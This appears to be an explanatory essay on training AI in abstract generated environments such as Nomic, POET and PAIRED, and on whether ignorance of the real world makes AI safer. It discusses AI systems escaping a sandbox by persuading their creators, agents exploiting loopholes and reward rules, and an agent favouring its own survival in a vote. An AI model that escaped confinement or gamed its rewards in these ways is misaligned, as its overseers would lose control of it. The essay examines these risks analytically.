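# Training general intelligence in abstract environments cut off from the real world

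## What it means to train an AI without the real world

Most AI systems learn from records of the real world. A chatbot learns from text that people wrote, an image generator from photographs and drawings, and a driving system from filmed traffic. A smaller line of research trains AI without these records, in *abstract environments*, which are worlds or sources of data defined by formal rules and not built to record facts about the real world. Examples include board games, grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule, and random programs that generate tables of meaningless numbers. Algorithms can produce such worlds, tasks and data in any quantity, a process researchers call *procedural generation*.

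People propose training an AI without the real world for two largely unrelated reasons. Some hope that a system can become intelligent this way. Others hope that a system that knows nothing about the world, and in particular nothing about people, will be less dangerous.

### The capability claim and the safety claim

The capability claim is that training in abstract environments can produce ability that carries over to many other kinds of task. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) ask, "is natural language the only path to intelligence?" They object that high-quality text is finite, carries human biases and mixes knowledge with reasoning. They suspect that text works as training material mainly because of its structure, and hardly because of its subject matter. If so, richly structured data with no subject matter might provide much of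 the same benefit. In the long term, they want to train a model entirely on computer-generated data first, and only then on a small, curated body of text from which it would learn what words mean.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error, thinks this is the wrong approach. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is massively more complex than any simulator or agent, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. On that view, a system trained in a simulator would still have most of its learning ahead of it.

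The safety claim is that much of the danger of a capable AI comes from what it knows, such as how to deceive people, how computer networks work, and that it is a program somebody can switch off. Without such knowledge, even a clever system has little to plan with. Jacob Cannell made an early version of this argument in a forum post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*. Cannell proposed raising a community of AIs inside a virtual universe, which they would not try to escape because they would not believe anything existed outside it. One commenter replied that humans are the weak point, since the AI would find a way to talk its creators into releasing it. Cannell answered that this assumes too much if the AI does not believe it has creators. Another commenter asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could keep a brilliant, manipulative adult fooled in the same way. The disagreement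 is over whether a system much more intelligent than its keepers would stay ignorant.

Either claim can be true without the other. A program that plays only Go has neither knowledge of the world nor general ability. A system might also gain general ability from abstract training, then learn about the real world so quickly once exposed to it that its initial lack of knowledge would protect people only briefly.

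### Weights, rewards and examples

Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of having programmers write it by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers do this with deep learning, in which a model passes data through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a *weight*, and the weights store what the model learns. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights to make the output slightly better, repeating this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the right answer is the next fragment.

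*Reinforcement learning* trains a model without giving it the right answers. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, describes it as learning by trial and error to maximise a reward set by the person training the model. In a board game, the reward might be one point for a win and nothing for a loss. The system can play against copies of itself, which is called *self-play*, so it does not need human opponents. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company David Silver launched to reach superintelligence by reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

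Both kinds of training change the weights. A finished model can also learn from its input without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, a chatbot given five invented words and their meanings can use them for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation starts without them. A model cannot do well on the data of Lee and colleagues without in-context learning. Each sequence in that data shows a small grid changing over time under a different, randomly drawn rule. Memorising one rule doesn't help with the next, so the model has to infer the current rule from the earlier grids in the sequence.

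### How far a skill carries

*Transfer* is better performance on one kind of task because of training on another. Researchers use the word for very different distances.

The smallest step is to a new level of the same game, as when a program trains on a thousand generated mazes and then solves one it has never seen. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training language models, tests this with held-out seeds. A seed is the number from which a generator builds a particular level, and training never uses the held-out ones. Success shows that the program did more than memorise its levels, but not whether it would be any better at a different game, such as chess.

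Transfer to a different game is a harder test. *Stratagem* (2026) trained language models by self-play and then tested them on games they had not trained on. They scored higher than models trained with SPIRAL, an earlier self-play method, by 0.20 on Snake, 0.20 on the dice game Pig Dice, and 0.08 on Truth and Deception. This comparison shows which method transfers better, but not how much either one improves a model that has had no self-play training.

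For transfer to a real task, there is an experiment with robots. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, trained a model on random mathematical control problems and on nothing that came from a robot, physical or simulated. In one type of problem the "state" is just a list of numbers, *x*, which changes at each step by the rule

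xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + bₐ + ε

Here A makes each number decay slowly, bₐ is a fixed push that depends on the chosen action a, and ε is a little random noise. A randomly drawn policy picks the actions, and the model has to predict which action goes with each state. The team shuffled the order of the numbers in every dataset, so the model couldn't learn that the third number, for example, always means speed, and had to work out each system from the examples in its input.

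The team then tested the model on recordings of real machines: a robot arm, a wheeled vehicle, a legged robot and a pair of drones. The model saw half of a stretch of recording and predicted each action in the other half from 64 possibilities. A *zero-shot* test usually means one on a new task with no further training on it. The team uses the word more narrowly, to mean that no robot data went into the training; the test itself was "few-shot", since the model had examples of each robot's behaviour in its input. The model was right about 17% of the time, compared with 1.6% for blind guessing and about 4% for a model trained on a more generic kind of random data. This shows real but modest transfer, and only in predicting a robot's actions, not in controlling one. A model trained on real robot data did far better on the datasets it had trained on, but the abstract model did better on tasks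 that were new to both.

### Ignorance and confinement

The safety claim is about *knowledge isolation*, which means training a system without any data about the real world. This is easy to confuse with *channel isolation*, which limits what a running system can receive from or send to the outside.

A chatbot running on a laptop with no internet connection has channel isolation but no knowledge isolation. Text comes in only from the keyboard and goes out only to the screen, but the model's weights still hold what it learned from a vast body of human writing, including a good deal about persuasion, software and AI itself. Anybody can set this up with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people can use such models outside monitored environments.

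A program that learned Go purely by playing against itself could be connected to an internet server to play thousands of strangers. It would then have a channel to the outside, but no data about the outside beyond the positions on a board. Other arrangements partly combine the two kinds of isolation. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, a later proposal by Cannell, information generally flows only out of a simulated world. Human judges outside the simulation inspect the agents' thoughts, and the agents do not know that anyone is judging them.

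Knowledge isolation describes a system's training, so the system can still learn about the real world once it is running. The Go program will learn nothing about people from its opponents, because its only input is board positions, but a more general learner might. The model that Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues built had never been trained on data from a robot, yet it needed at most a thousand recorded time steps to start predicting one. The better an abstract environment trains a system to learn from its input, the less useful the system's ignorance is once someone gives it access to real-world data, and people who want to use the system will want to give it that access.

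### How human knowledge gets in

These systems are usually less isolated than described. Human knowledge can enter through the data, the starting weights, and the designers' choice of rules and rewards.

Data can carry information about the real world even when every fact in them is false. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models on fictional facts that a program generates from templates. ("Multi-hop" questions require chaining several facts together.) The models improved on real-world questions even though none of the invented facts overlaps with the real ones in the tests, so the training can't have given them the answers. But a person wrote the templates, and invented facts about invented people, in ordinary language, would still convey that people have parents and jobs. The paper leaves open how far the skill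 of combining facts extends, since real questions also require knowledge.

The starting weights are probably a bigger source of real-world knowledge. *Play to Generalize* (2025) took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing model that handles both images and text, and trained it further on simple visual games such as Snake. It then outscored models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The games contained no mathematics problems, but the starting model had already been trained on human text and pictures. The games may have taught it to reason, or only to make better use of mathematics it already knew.

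A result from *REASONING GYM* (2025), a library of procedurally generated puzzles, makes the second explanation seem more likely. Language models trained on its games stopped improving early and stayed poor at them, yet they gained 21.8% on algebra. The researchers attribute the gain to skill at satisfying constraints carrying over from the games. But it is hard to see how models could learn that much algebra from games they barely learned to play, unless they already knew most of it. An experimenter can rule this out by starting from random weights, as Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues did.

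Even then, the designers have to decide which worlds are worth generating, because no learning method beats all others across every possible problem (the no-free-lunch theorem). The robot experiment used no robot data, but the team included the slowly decaying systems because they knew that physical systems change smoothly. Those systems alone did as well on the real robots as the full mixture of problems. Lee and colleagues measured how far a file-compression program could shrink each sequence and kept the less compressible ones. They also found that models of computer code gain most from simpler rules, while models of mathematics and web text gain most from more complex ones, so tuning the data this way requires knowing something about the target domain.

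Games are an even clearer case, since people invented most of them. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) use AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of open-endedness, meaning a process that keeps producing things an observer finds both new and learnable. They add that people find AlphaGo's discoveries new and learnable largely because humans invented Go.

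For the capability claim, this mostly affects which cause we should credit. It is more of a problem for the safety claim, because an environment that designers chose for its resemblance to the real world contains clues about the real world.

### What counts as general

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an AI general-purpose if it can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. Hughes and colleagues set a higher bar for artificial general intelligence, which must reach human-level performance on a wide range of tasks. The capability claim is best read as a matter of degree. An ability is more general the more varied the tasks it shows up in, counting only tasks whose rules differ from those of the training. Hughes and colleagues class AlphaGo as narrow even though it beats the best human players, because self-play of this kind cannot by itself lead to discoveries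 that draw on several different fields.

How much any particular system supports either claim then depends on the answers to these questions:

- What human knowledge entered, whether through the data, the starting weights or the design? A system that began as a language model is weak evidence about what games alone can teach.
- What transfer did the tests show: to new levels, to different games or to real tasks? And did the experimenters compare the system with one that had skipped the abstract training?
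- What channel to the world remained while the system ran, and did information flow in, out or both ways?

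## Nomic, a game whose players change its rules

Nomic is a game in which changing a rule is a move. Peter Suber, a philosopher at Earlham College, invented it in 1982, and it first appeared that June in Douglas Hofstadter's column in *Scientific American*, as Suber recounts in *A Game of Self-Amendment*. He wanted to illustrate the thesis of his book on law, *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), that a constitution's amendment clause can authorise its own amendment.

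### The initial rules

Suber's text of *Nomic* starts the game with 29 rules. Sixteen of them, numbered 101 to 116, are "immutable" and the other thirteen, 201 to 213, are "mutable". Players can amend or repeal a mutable rule directly. To change an immutable rule, they must first vote unanimously to make it mutable, then amend it as a separate step. If the two kinds conflict, the immutable rule takes precedence, much as a constitution overrides a statute.

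Players can amend any rule, even Rule 101, which tells them to obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to Suber insisting that this one, at least, should be unchangeable. Suber replied that the rule is there precisely so that players can amend it, and that if they do, "they deserve what they get".

On each turn, a player proposes one rule change, which everyone votes on, and then throws a die and adds the number to their score. A proposal needs a unanimous vote for the first two circuits of the table and a simple majority after that, unless the players have already amended the voting rule. A player whose proposal fails loses 10 points. Once proposals can pass without unanimity, each player who votes against a successful one gains 10 points. The first player to reach 100 points wins. Suber made the scoring "deliberately boring" so that players would soon replace it.

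If players disagree about whether a move is legal, the player who had the previous turn becomes the Judge, and only a unanimous vote of the others can overrule the Judge's decision. If the rules don't cover the question or contradict each other, the Judge must first consider custom and "the spirit of the game". If the move still seems equally legal and illegal, or nobody can settle the matter for good, the first player who cannot complete a turn wins under Rule 213. A player can therefore win by getting the others to pass a rule that looks harmless but creates a paradox, and many people play mainly for this.

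### Why it looks like a seed for general intelligence

Ordinary self-play produces specialists. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, needs the rules of each game before training starts, and an unfamiliar game would leave it "completely flummoxed", according to Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*. A Nomic player cannot specialise like this because the rules may change by the next turn. To write a useful rule, the player has to work out how it will interact with the existing rules, and to get it adopted, the player has to predict how the others will vote. If the other players are copies of the same learner, they get harder to predict as it improves.

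The game also starts small and has no fixed limit. Its initial rules fit on a few pages, but Suber writes that a game "may embrace anything at the vote of the players", so players could add a chessboard, a stock market or a theorem-proving contest. (Rule 209 allows at most 25 mutable rules at a time, but players can repeal it.) Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, see something similar in biology and society. They want algorithms that can change the rules for changing their own rules, and they expect these to produce a deeper kind of novelty than systems that only change their rules.

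But a growing rulebook doesn't necessarily make the players more capable. They could add a new holiday to the calendar every turn for a thousand turns and learn nothing. Open-endedness requires novelty that is learnable, and nothing in Nomic pushes the players to produce it. Nothing pushes them towards rules that resemble problems outside the game either, so even a very strong player might have no skills that transfer outside it.

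### A version written as a program

An AI that has never seen human language would need a formal version of Nomic, in which the rules are a program and a move is an edit to it. Here is a toy example with three players, A, B and C, who propose edits in turn. The program has three lines:

1. An edit takes effect if all three players vote for it.
2. A player earns one point when their edit takes effect.
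3. The first player with ten points wins, and the game stops.

Reinforcement learning trains each agent with a reward of 1 if the program names it the winner and 0 otherwise.

*Move 1.* A proposes changing "all three players" in line 1 to "at least two players". Everyone votes for it, since each will then need only one ally.

*Move 2.* B proposes a fourth line: before each vote, the proposer writes down how the other two will vote, and earns three points if the prediction is right. It passes. This is a desirable kind of growth, because the game now rewards players for understanding each other.

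*Move 3.* C proposes replacing line 3 with "a coin toss decides whether A or C wins, and the game stops". B votes against it. A votes for it, because it raises A's chance of winning from roughly one in three to one in two. The edit passes and the game ends after the prediction rule has applied only once.

The same move works in larger groups. In an evenly matched game of *n* players, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. With three or more players, the smallest possible majority is smaller than the whole group, so its members improve their odds by voting to share the win among themselves. Requiring unanimity doesn't fix this, because reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by some factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. In a three-player game, an immediate lottery among all the players is worth 1/3 to each, while playing on for *t* more moves is worth only γᵗ/3, so all three should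 vote to stop and hold the lottery.

Training repeats the game many thousands of times and strengthens whatever behavior came before a reward. Once the agents discover the edit that ends the game, they will make it earlier and earlier, until almost every game lasts a move or two. Games that short can't produce the complicated rulebooks that were supposed to make the agents intelligent.

Suber's Rule 112 requires that winning always consist of reaching some number of points, but it lets players change both the number and how they earn points. It therefore doesn't stop a majority from passing a rule that gives player C a hundred points for being C. The experimenter could also prevent players from changing the scoring, but then they would be learning a fixed game that the experimenter chose, with some adjustable rules around it. The other option is to reward the agents for something other than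 winning, such as making games that another agent can learn from. That requires choosing useful tasks automatically, which is the problem that the systems POET and PAIRED were built to solve.

People playing Nomic mostly don't have this problem, because they want to enjoy an evening of play and a game that ends on the third move is no fun. The reward in the toy version gives players no such motive.

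### The judge and the language

Suber warned that writing Nomic as software is harder than it looks. The program has to be as easy to modify as the rules, or it will hold back play. It can also easily end up making decisions that belong to the players, even small ones such as how to renumber rules after an amendment. Code often has to be more precise than the rule it implements, and a programmer who picks one reading of the rule usurps the Judge's role.

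Making the code the rules removes the gap between a rule and its interpretation, but the program still needs something to run it. A player could propose an edit that sends the program into an endless loop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell in advance whether a program will ever finish, so the experimenter has to impose a time limit, set outside the program where no player can amend it.

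Ordinary play also assumes much human knowledge. Rule 111 lets players argue against a proposal "of questionable value", and Rule 113 lets a player judge whether a penalty is worse than losing. An agent starting from random weights cannot understand such phrases. Training it on human text first would solve that, but the agent would no longer be isolated from human knowledge. The formal version has a different problem, because random edits to a program nearly always break it. The designers would probably have to supply a set of valid edits, which would limit what the game could become.

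### What happened when people played in code

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, tried a code-based version with friends. In his proposal, *Automated Nomic* (2019), the rules are files in a shared code repository, a turn is a suggested edit, and automatic tests replace the Judge. Kaufman acknowledged that this is less flexible than the original because players cannot change the website that hosts the code or the service that runs the tests. *Github Nomic* uses the same kind of website but keeps its rules in English, so people still have to interpret them. Kaufman's first game began with one rule, which required every listed player to approve an edit. The nine players soon lowered this to two thirds because collecting approvals had become tedious, according to his *Nomic Report* (2019).

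All three games that Kaufman described ended through a loophole. In the first, players could transfer points if the player losing them consented, and the rules allowed negative balances. Kaufman and a player called David agreed to toss a coin, with the loser transferring at least 100,000 points to the winner, which was enough to win the game. David won the toss and the game. According to *Nomic Report III* (2019), Kaufman then realised that any player could have won alone by adding a fake account and taking points from it.

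A random number decided the winner of the second game, and an edit by Kaufman derived that number from a digital fingerprint of the latest change to the code. Another player, Chelsea Voss, saw that the fingerprint depended on the time of the change and picked a time that made her the winner (*Nomic Game 2*, 2019). Kaufman won the third game before everyone had joined. In *Nomic Game 3* (2019), Kaufman describes submitting two edits. Each added a million points and created the same file, which subtracted slightly more than a million. The software merged the two copies of the file into one, so the gain counted twice and the loss once.

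The first game lasted about three and a half weeks, the second a week at most and the third about two days. The players were people playing for fun, with no training process pushing them to win, yet they found the shortcuts faster each time. The last two wins also depended on how the version-control software worked, which no rule of the game described. This matters for the safety claim because an agent whose moves are edits to running code can learn about the computer running the game, which is part of the real world.

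### Language models as lawmakers

Nobody appears to have trained an agent from random weights on Nomic, so it is untested whether the game can produce any ability, let alone general ability. The closest experiments use language models already trained on human text.

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave ten open-weight models four legal dilemmas about AI, such as who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes. In each of five rounds, every model proposed a law, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned 10 points and a tied one earned 5. When all ten models played together, 90 of the 120 rounds had a clear winner. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. The models voted for their own proposals much more often in groups of five copies of the same model than in the mixed group. Llama 2 did so 87%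 of the time when it played with its copies.

Hota and Jokinen take the differences between the two settings as evidence that diverse groups deliberate better, but the groups also differ in size. Group size alone explains their finding that identical models form denser voting networks, for instance. With one vote each, five voters fill 5 of 20 possible links, or 25%, and ten voters fill 10 of 90, or 11%, which match the densities they report.

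NomicLaw also leaves out the part of Nomic that matters most here, which is that players change the rules of the game they are playing. The models could not change how they voted or scored, they never amended earlier laws, and no law had any effect. The experiment is about how language models argue, using ideas about justice and harm that they had learned from people.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five language-model agents share a fishery, and each needs seven fish a round to survive. They write laws as short Python programs, test them on a copy of the game and vote, and the laws that pass take effect. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of games in which the fishery lasted and nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.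 When the fishery could not feed everyone, lawmaking made almost no difference. The agents often proposed expelling someone, then voted the proposal down. They did consider how a law would affect them. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they removed another agent and 3% of the time when they removed the model itself.

These agents could not win by voting themselves the winners, because they could not change the fish, the hunger or the program that checks each law. This design avoids the collapse in the toy game by giving up full self-amendment. A similar experiment, *Internal vs. External* (2026), lets language models vote to add, modify or repeal a constitution's rules, but those rules are written guidance for agents playing a separate game.

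### Discovering rules that somebody else wrote

Nomic players know the current rules and have to invent the next ones. The reverse task, working out the hidden rules of an invented world, is easier to score. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 70 small games. Each game shows the player a short string of characters and a few possible actions, without explaining the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has learned to build a bridge by activating the letter n, but then meets a barrier three characters wide that the bridge is too short to cross. Many games have a "creative mode" for experiments, where the player can discover that standing on a ~ while activating the n makes the bridge three times as long.

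The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, won 50 of the 70 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when the researchers gave it the rules in plain English, so its difficulty was almost entirely in discovering the rules. For every game, at least one person won on their first attempt. This is a demanding standard for a single model, because different people could beat different games and many of the players were keen puzzle solvers.

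In August 2026, Clark guessed in *Import AI 469* that AI would match humans on these games by the middle of 2027. The next month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Schema* that GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting won 19 of the 21 public games unaided and all 21 with their software, also called Schema. The software has the model write its theory of the game as a program. It then replays every past move to find wrong predictions, uses the program to search for a plan, and stops acting as soon as the real game differs from what the program predicted. At medium effort, Schema raised wins from 11 to 19. Zeng and colleagues tested only the public games, although Battleday and colleagues had found that Gemini did about equally well on public and private ones.

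So models trained on human data can cope with worlds that nobody had described to them, but it is unclear which part of their training makes this possible. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now use so many reinforcement learning environments that a new short game is often similar to something the model has practised. If so, artificial environments contribute to the skill, but in models that have also learned from a vast amount of human text. Knowledge of human ideas also helps in these games, and an agent trained only on Nomic would lack it. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, the meaning of each word is a clue to what the brackets around it do.

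The results matter for the safety claim because they suggest that a capable model can work out the rules of its world without being told them. However, DiG-bench was designed for players to succeed and gave them room to experiment. Someone building a world to keep a secret would restrict experimentation, but would still have to leave the system enough freedom to learn anything useful.

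## POET and PAIRED, which generate their own training tasks

Nothing in Nomic pushes the players towards rules worth learning. POET and PAIRED, which work in simple simulated worlds, instead pick each new task to be hard enough to teach the learner something but easy enough for it to make progress. The hope behind POET is that such a process could go on raising the difficulty forever without people having to think of the tasks.

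### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues give a formal definition of a process that keeps going in this way. A system produces a series of items, such as mazes, Go strategies or scientific papers, and an observer tries to predict the later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

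- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- *Learnability:* whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

In words, an observer who stops watching at any point will always miss bigger surprises, but continuing to watch makes them better at predicting what comes next.

White noise on a television fails this test because the observer soon learns that every pixel is random, and after that no picture is harder to predict than the one before. If somebody keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the observer keeps being surprised, but watching the earlier kinds doesn't help predict the next one, so the series isn't learnable.

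A solved game also fails, at least for an observer who knows the solution. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows perfect play in Go and watches successive versions of AlphaZero. If the oracle only predicts how often each version will win against it, no version surprises it. A human expert would find the same versions new and instructive. An average player would eventually be unable to learn from them.

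A growing body of science passes the test, as when a research student reads another laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper makes the later ones less surprising.

Under the definition, the observer chooses which errors count. The student, for example, cares about a paper's method but not its font. A program that generates tasks therefore needs some measure of which differences between tasks matter, and finding one has been hard.

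### POET's obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that the program generated. A short list of numbers sets each course's stump height, gap width, stair height, number of stairs and ground roughness. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

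POET starts with one flat course and one walker, a small neural network with random weights. It then repeats three operations:

1. *Mutation.* Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and change some of the numbers slightly. It tries the same walker on each new course and throws out those where the walker scores below 50, which are too hard, or above 300, which are too easy. Among the rest it favours the most unusual. When there are more than 20 courses, the oldest drop out.
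2. *Training.* Each walker practises on its own course. POET tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the weights towards the copies that scored best.
3. *Transfer.* POET tries the walkers from the other courses on each course. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Transfer from a harder course can improve a walker's performance on an easier one. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping until, after hundreds of rounds of training, it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied this walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for a crouching walker with the same amount of training. About half of all attempts to replace a course's current walker succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no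 courses in the hardest of their three categories.

To test whether the detours were necessary, the team trained new walkers directly on five courses that POET had invented and solved. The best scores over five attempts per course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers had learned to stop in front of dangerous obstacles, because standing still loses almost no points and falling loses 100. The team also tried an ordinary curriculum, which started on flat ground and gradually made the obstacles harder, working towards a target course. It often solved courses in the easiest category but fell short in the two harder ones.

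The comparison somewhat favors POET. The targets were courses POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to reach a target chosen in advance. The curriculum also got only as much computation as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the target, not on its whole population. A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Still, the direct attempts failed so badly that the detours probably matter.

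POET used no human data and no pre-trained weights, but people chose the walker's body, the physics, the kinds of obstacle, the rewards and the cut-off scores. Skills carried over from one course to another, but all the courses belong to one family, and the network can only control the walker's four leg joints.

### Three mazes and a designer

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) object in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that POET wastes computation by generating many courses, testing every walker on them and discarding most of the courses by a hand-set threshold. Their method, PAIRED, trains a third agent to design the levels.

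In their main experiment, the designer builds a maze on a grid by placing the start, the goal and then one block after another. Two learners attempt it. The *protagonist* is the one that the experimenters want to train, and the *antagonist* is there for comparison. The designer's reward is the *regret*:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The antagonist earns the same reward as the designer, and the protagonist earns the negative of it. Suppose a learner scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, averaged over several attempts. Three mazes would then pay the designer as follows:

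| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: blocks surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial: the goal is next to the start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Useful: a winding but open path | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The designer is rewarded only for mazes that the protagonist can still learn from. Once the protagonist solves a maze 90% of the time, the designer's reward for it drops to just 0.1, and the designer has to find a different one. If learners also score more for finishing quickly, the designer does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist finishes that one fastest. The difficulty therefore rises in small steps.

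Simpler ways of generating mazes lack this property. A designer that gets more reward the worse the protagonist does will wall off the goal, and randomly placed blocks rarely form corridors.

In decision theory, regret compares a choice with the best choice available, but PAIRED uses the antagonist's result in place of the best one. If a maze has a solution that neither learner can find yet, its estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible maze. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the designer and antagonist jointly play their best response to the protagonist, and the protagonist plays its best response to them, then the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. However, training several agents against each other doesn't always lead to these mutual best responses.

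They then tested the protagonists zero-shot on mazes that people had designed. All the methods coped with simple layouts, but the differences on the hard ones were large:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Designer that minimises the protagonist's score | 10% | 0% |
| Random blocks | 0% | 0% |

So PAIRED's agents learned a navigation skill that agents trained with the other methods mostly lacked, but they failed the harder maze four times out of five. In both cases the test was a new level of the same game. The paper also reports that PAIRED beat an approximation of POET, but the approximation had no filter for difficulty, so the result is weak evidence that PAIRED would beat POET itself.

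### Why the tasks run out

Wang and colleagues capped the width of POET's gaps at 10 units, and they acknowledge that the system can eventually "max out" the difficulty. Raising the cap wouldn't help for long, because a walker with a fixed body can jump only so far. PAIRED's designer can arrange blocks in an enormous number of ways, but it can't add a locked door or a second player, because Dennis and colleagues gave it no parameter for either.

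An observer who has learned what the parameters do will therefore stop being surprised by new tasks, so the tasks no longer count as novel. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its agents can solve every possible terrain. They point out that even AdA, an agent trained in the much larger task space of XLand, began to plateau after about a month.

A generator can also stall long before it runs out of new tasks if it can't tell which ones are worth training on. Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score on a level, which nobody knows for complicated worlds. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that current estimates of regret miss challenging levels, and miss more as the environment grows. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) drops regret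 and scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one it always or never solves.

This measure takes little compute, but noise can inflate it. If a coin toss decides a level, the agent wins half the time however long it trains, and the level keeps the top score of 0.25. PAIRED could have a similar problem, because in practice it estimates regret as the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. On a level decided by coin tosses, this estimate would be about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though there is nothing to learn.

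### Asking a language model what is interesting

A generator can go beyond a fixed list of parameters by writing programs, since a program can describe any world that a computer can simulate. But most of these worlds are pointless. An agent could spend forever learning to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions, and each task would be learnable and technically new.

Researchers have tried to define interestingness with formulas, but optimising for them produced tasks that met the definition without being interesting. *OMNI* (2023) instead uses a foundation model, a large model trained on human data, to judge interestingness, on the theory that it has learned from that data what people find interesting. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or only by how fast the agent was improving.

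*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) combined this idea with generated code. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed. A language model is given some similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one in English. A language model then writes the simulated world and the reward as a Python program. The system compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and rejects it if it is dull. Otherwise, reinforcement learning trains a simulated robot on the task, and more generated code checks whether the robot succeeded. After a failure, the system can make the task easier and try again.

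In one run the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6. For example, after they learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too. Without the instructions and checks about interestingness, the system produced less varied tasks. Fewer tasks also counted as new, solved and interesting, but a foundation model judged which ones were interesting, so this part of the evidence is a little circular.

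The automatic judgement of success is also a weak point, because it agreed with human judges only 72.7% of the time and a wrong verdict puts a task in the wrong part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues also used a single physics simulator and trained a separate specialist for each task. They give no evidence that any robot became more generally capable.

OMNI-EPIC brings back the human knowledge that POET and PAIRED mostly left out. The robots never read any text, but their worlds contain bridges, buttons, levers and doors because the language model learned from people who live among such things. An agent in these worlds could learn a good deal about its makers from what they consider worth doing.

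### What happens without human documents

PAIRED needs an antagonist to show that a level can be solved. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hint instead. A language model writes a game as a program, along with a hint that must not give away the answer, then plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The difference in average score is the regret. In one game about audio settings, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, a regret of 0.35. Regret makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on keeping the player's win rate near the range of 40% to 60%, a criterion much like POET's filter.

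Their largest model, which has 30 billion weights, improved from 50.2 to 58.3 on average across eight tests that it had not trained on. It reached only 53.0 when trained on the best fixed set of environments, so adapting the environments to the model seems to help. Most of the gain came from procedurally generated puzzles, where scores rose by up to 18.3 points. Scores rose by 5.4 points on science questions, 4.1 on programming and only about 1 on competition mathematics. The training therefore transferred to real tasks, but the model had already learned a great deal of science and programming.

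The designer also reads from 15,000 mathematics and science documents while it writes the games. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the diversity of the games fell from 0.68 to 0.04, where 1 means every game is different. When they kept the documents but stopped training the designer and removed its memory of earlier games, diversity was 0.70. So nearly all the variety came from human writing, and training the designer mainly helped it get the difficulty right. They report that Ivison (2026) saw a similar collapse when a task-setter without documents ended up writing a handful of nearly identical programs and learned to exploit the rewards for diversity.

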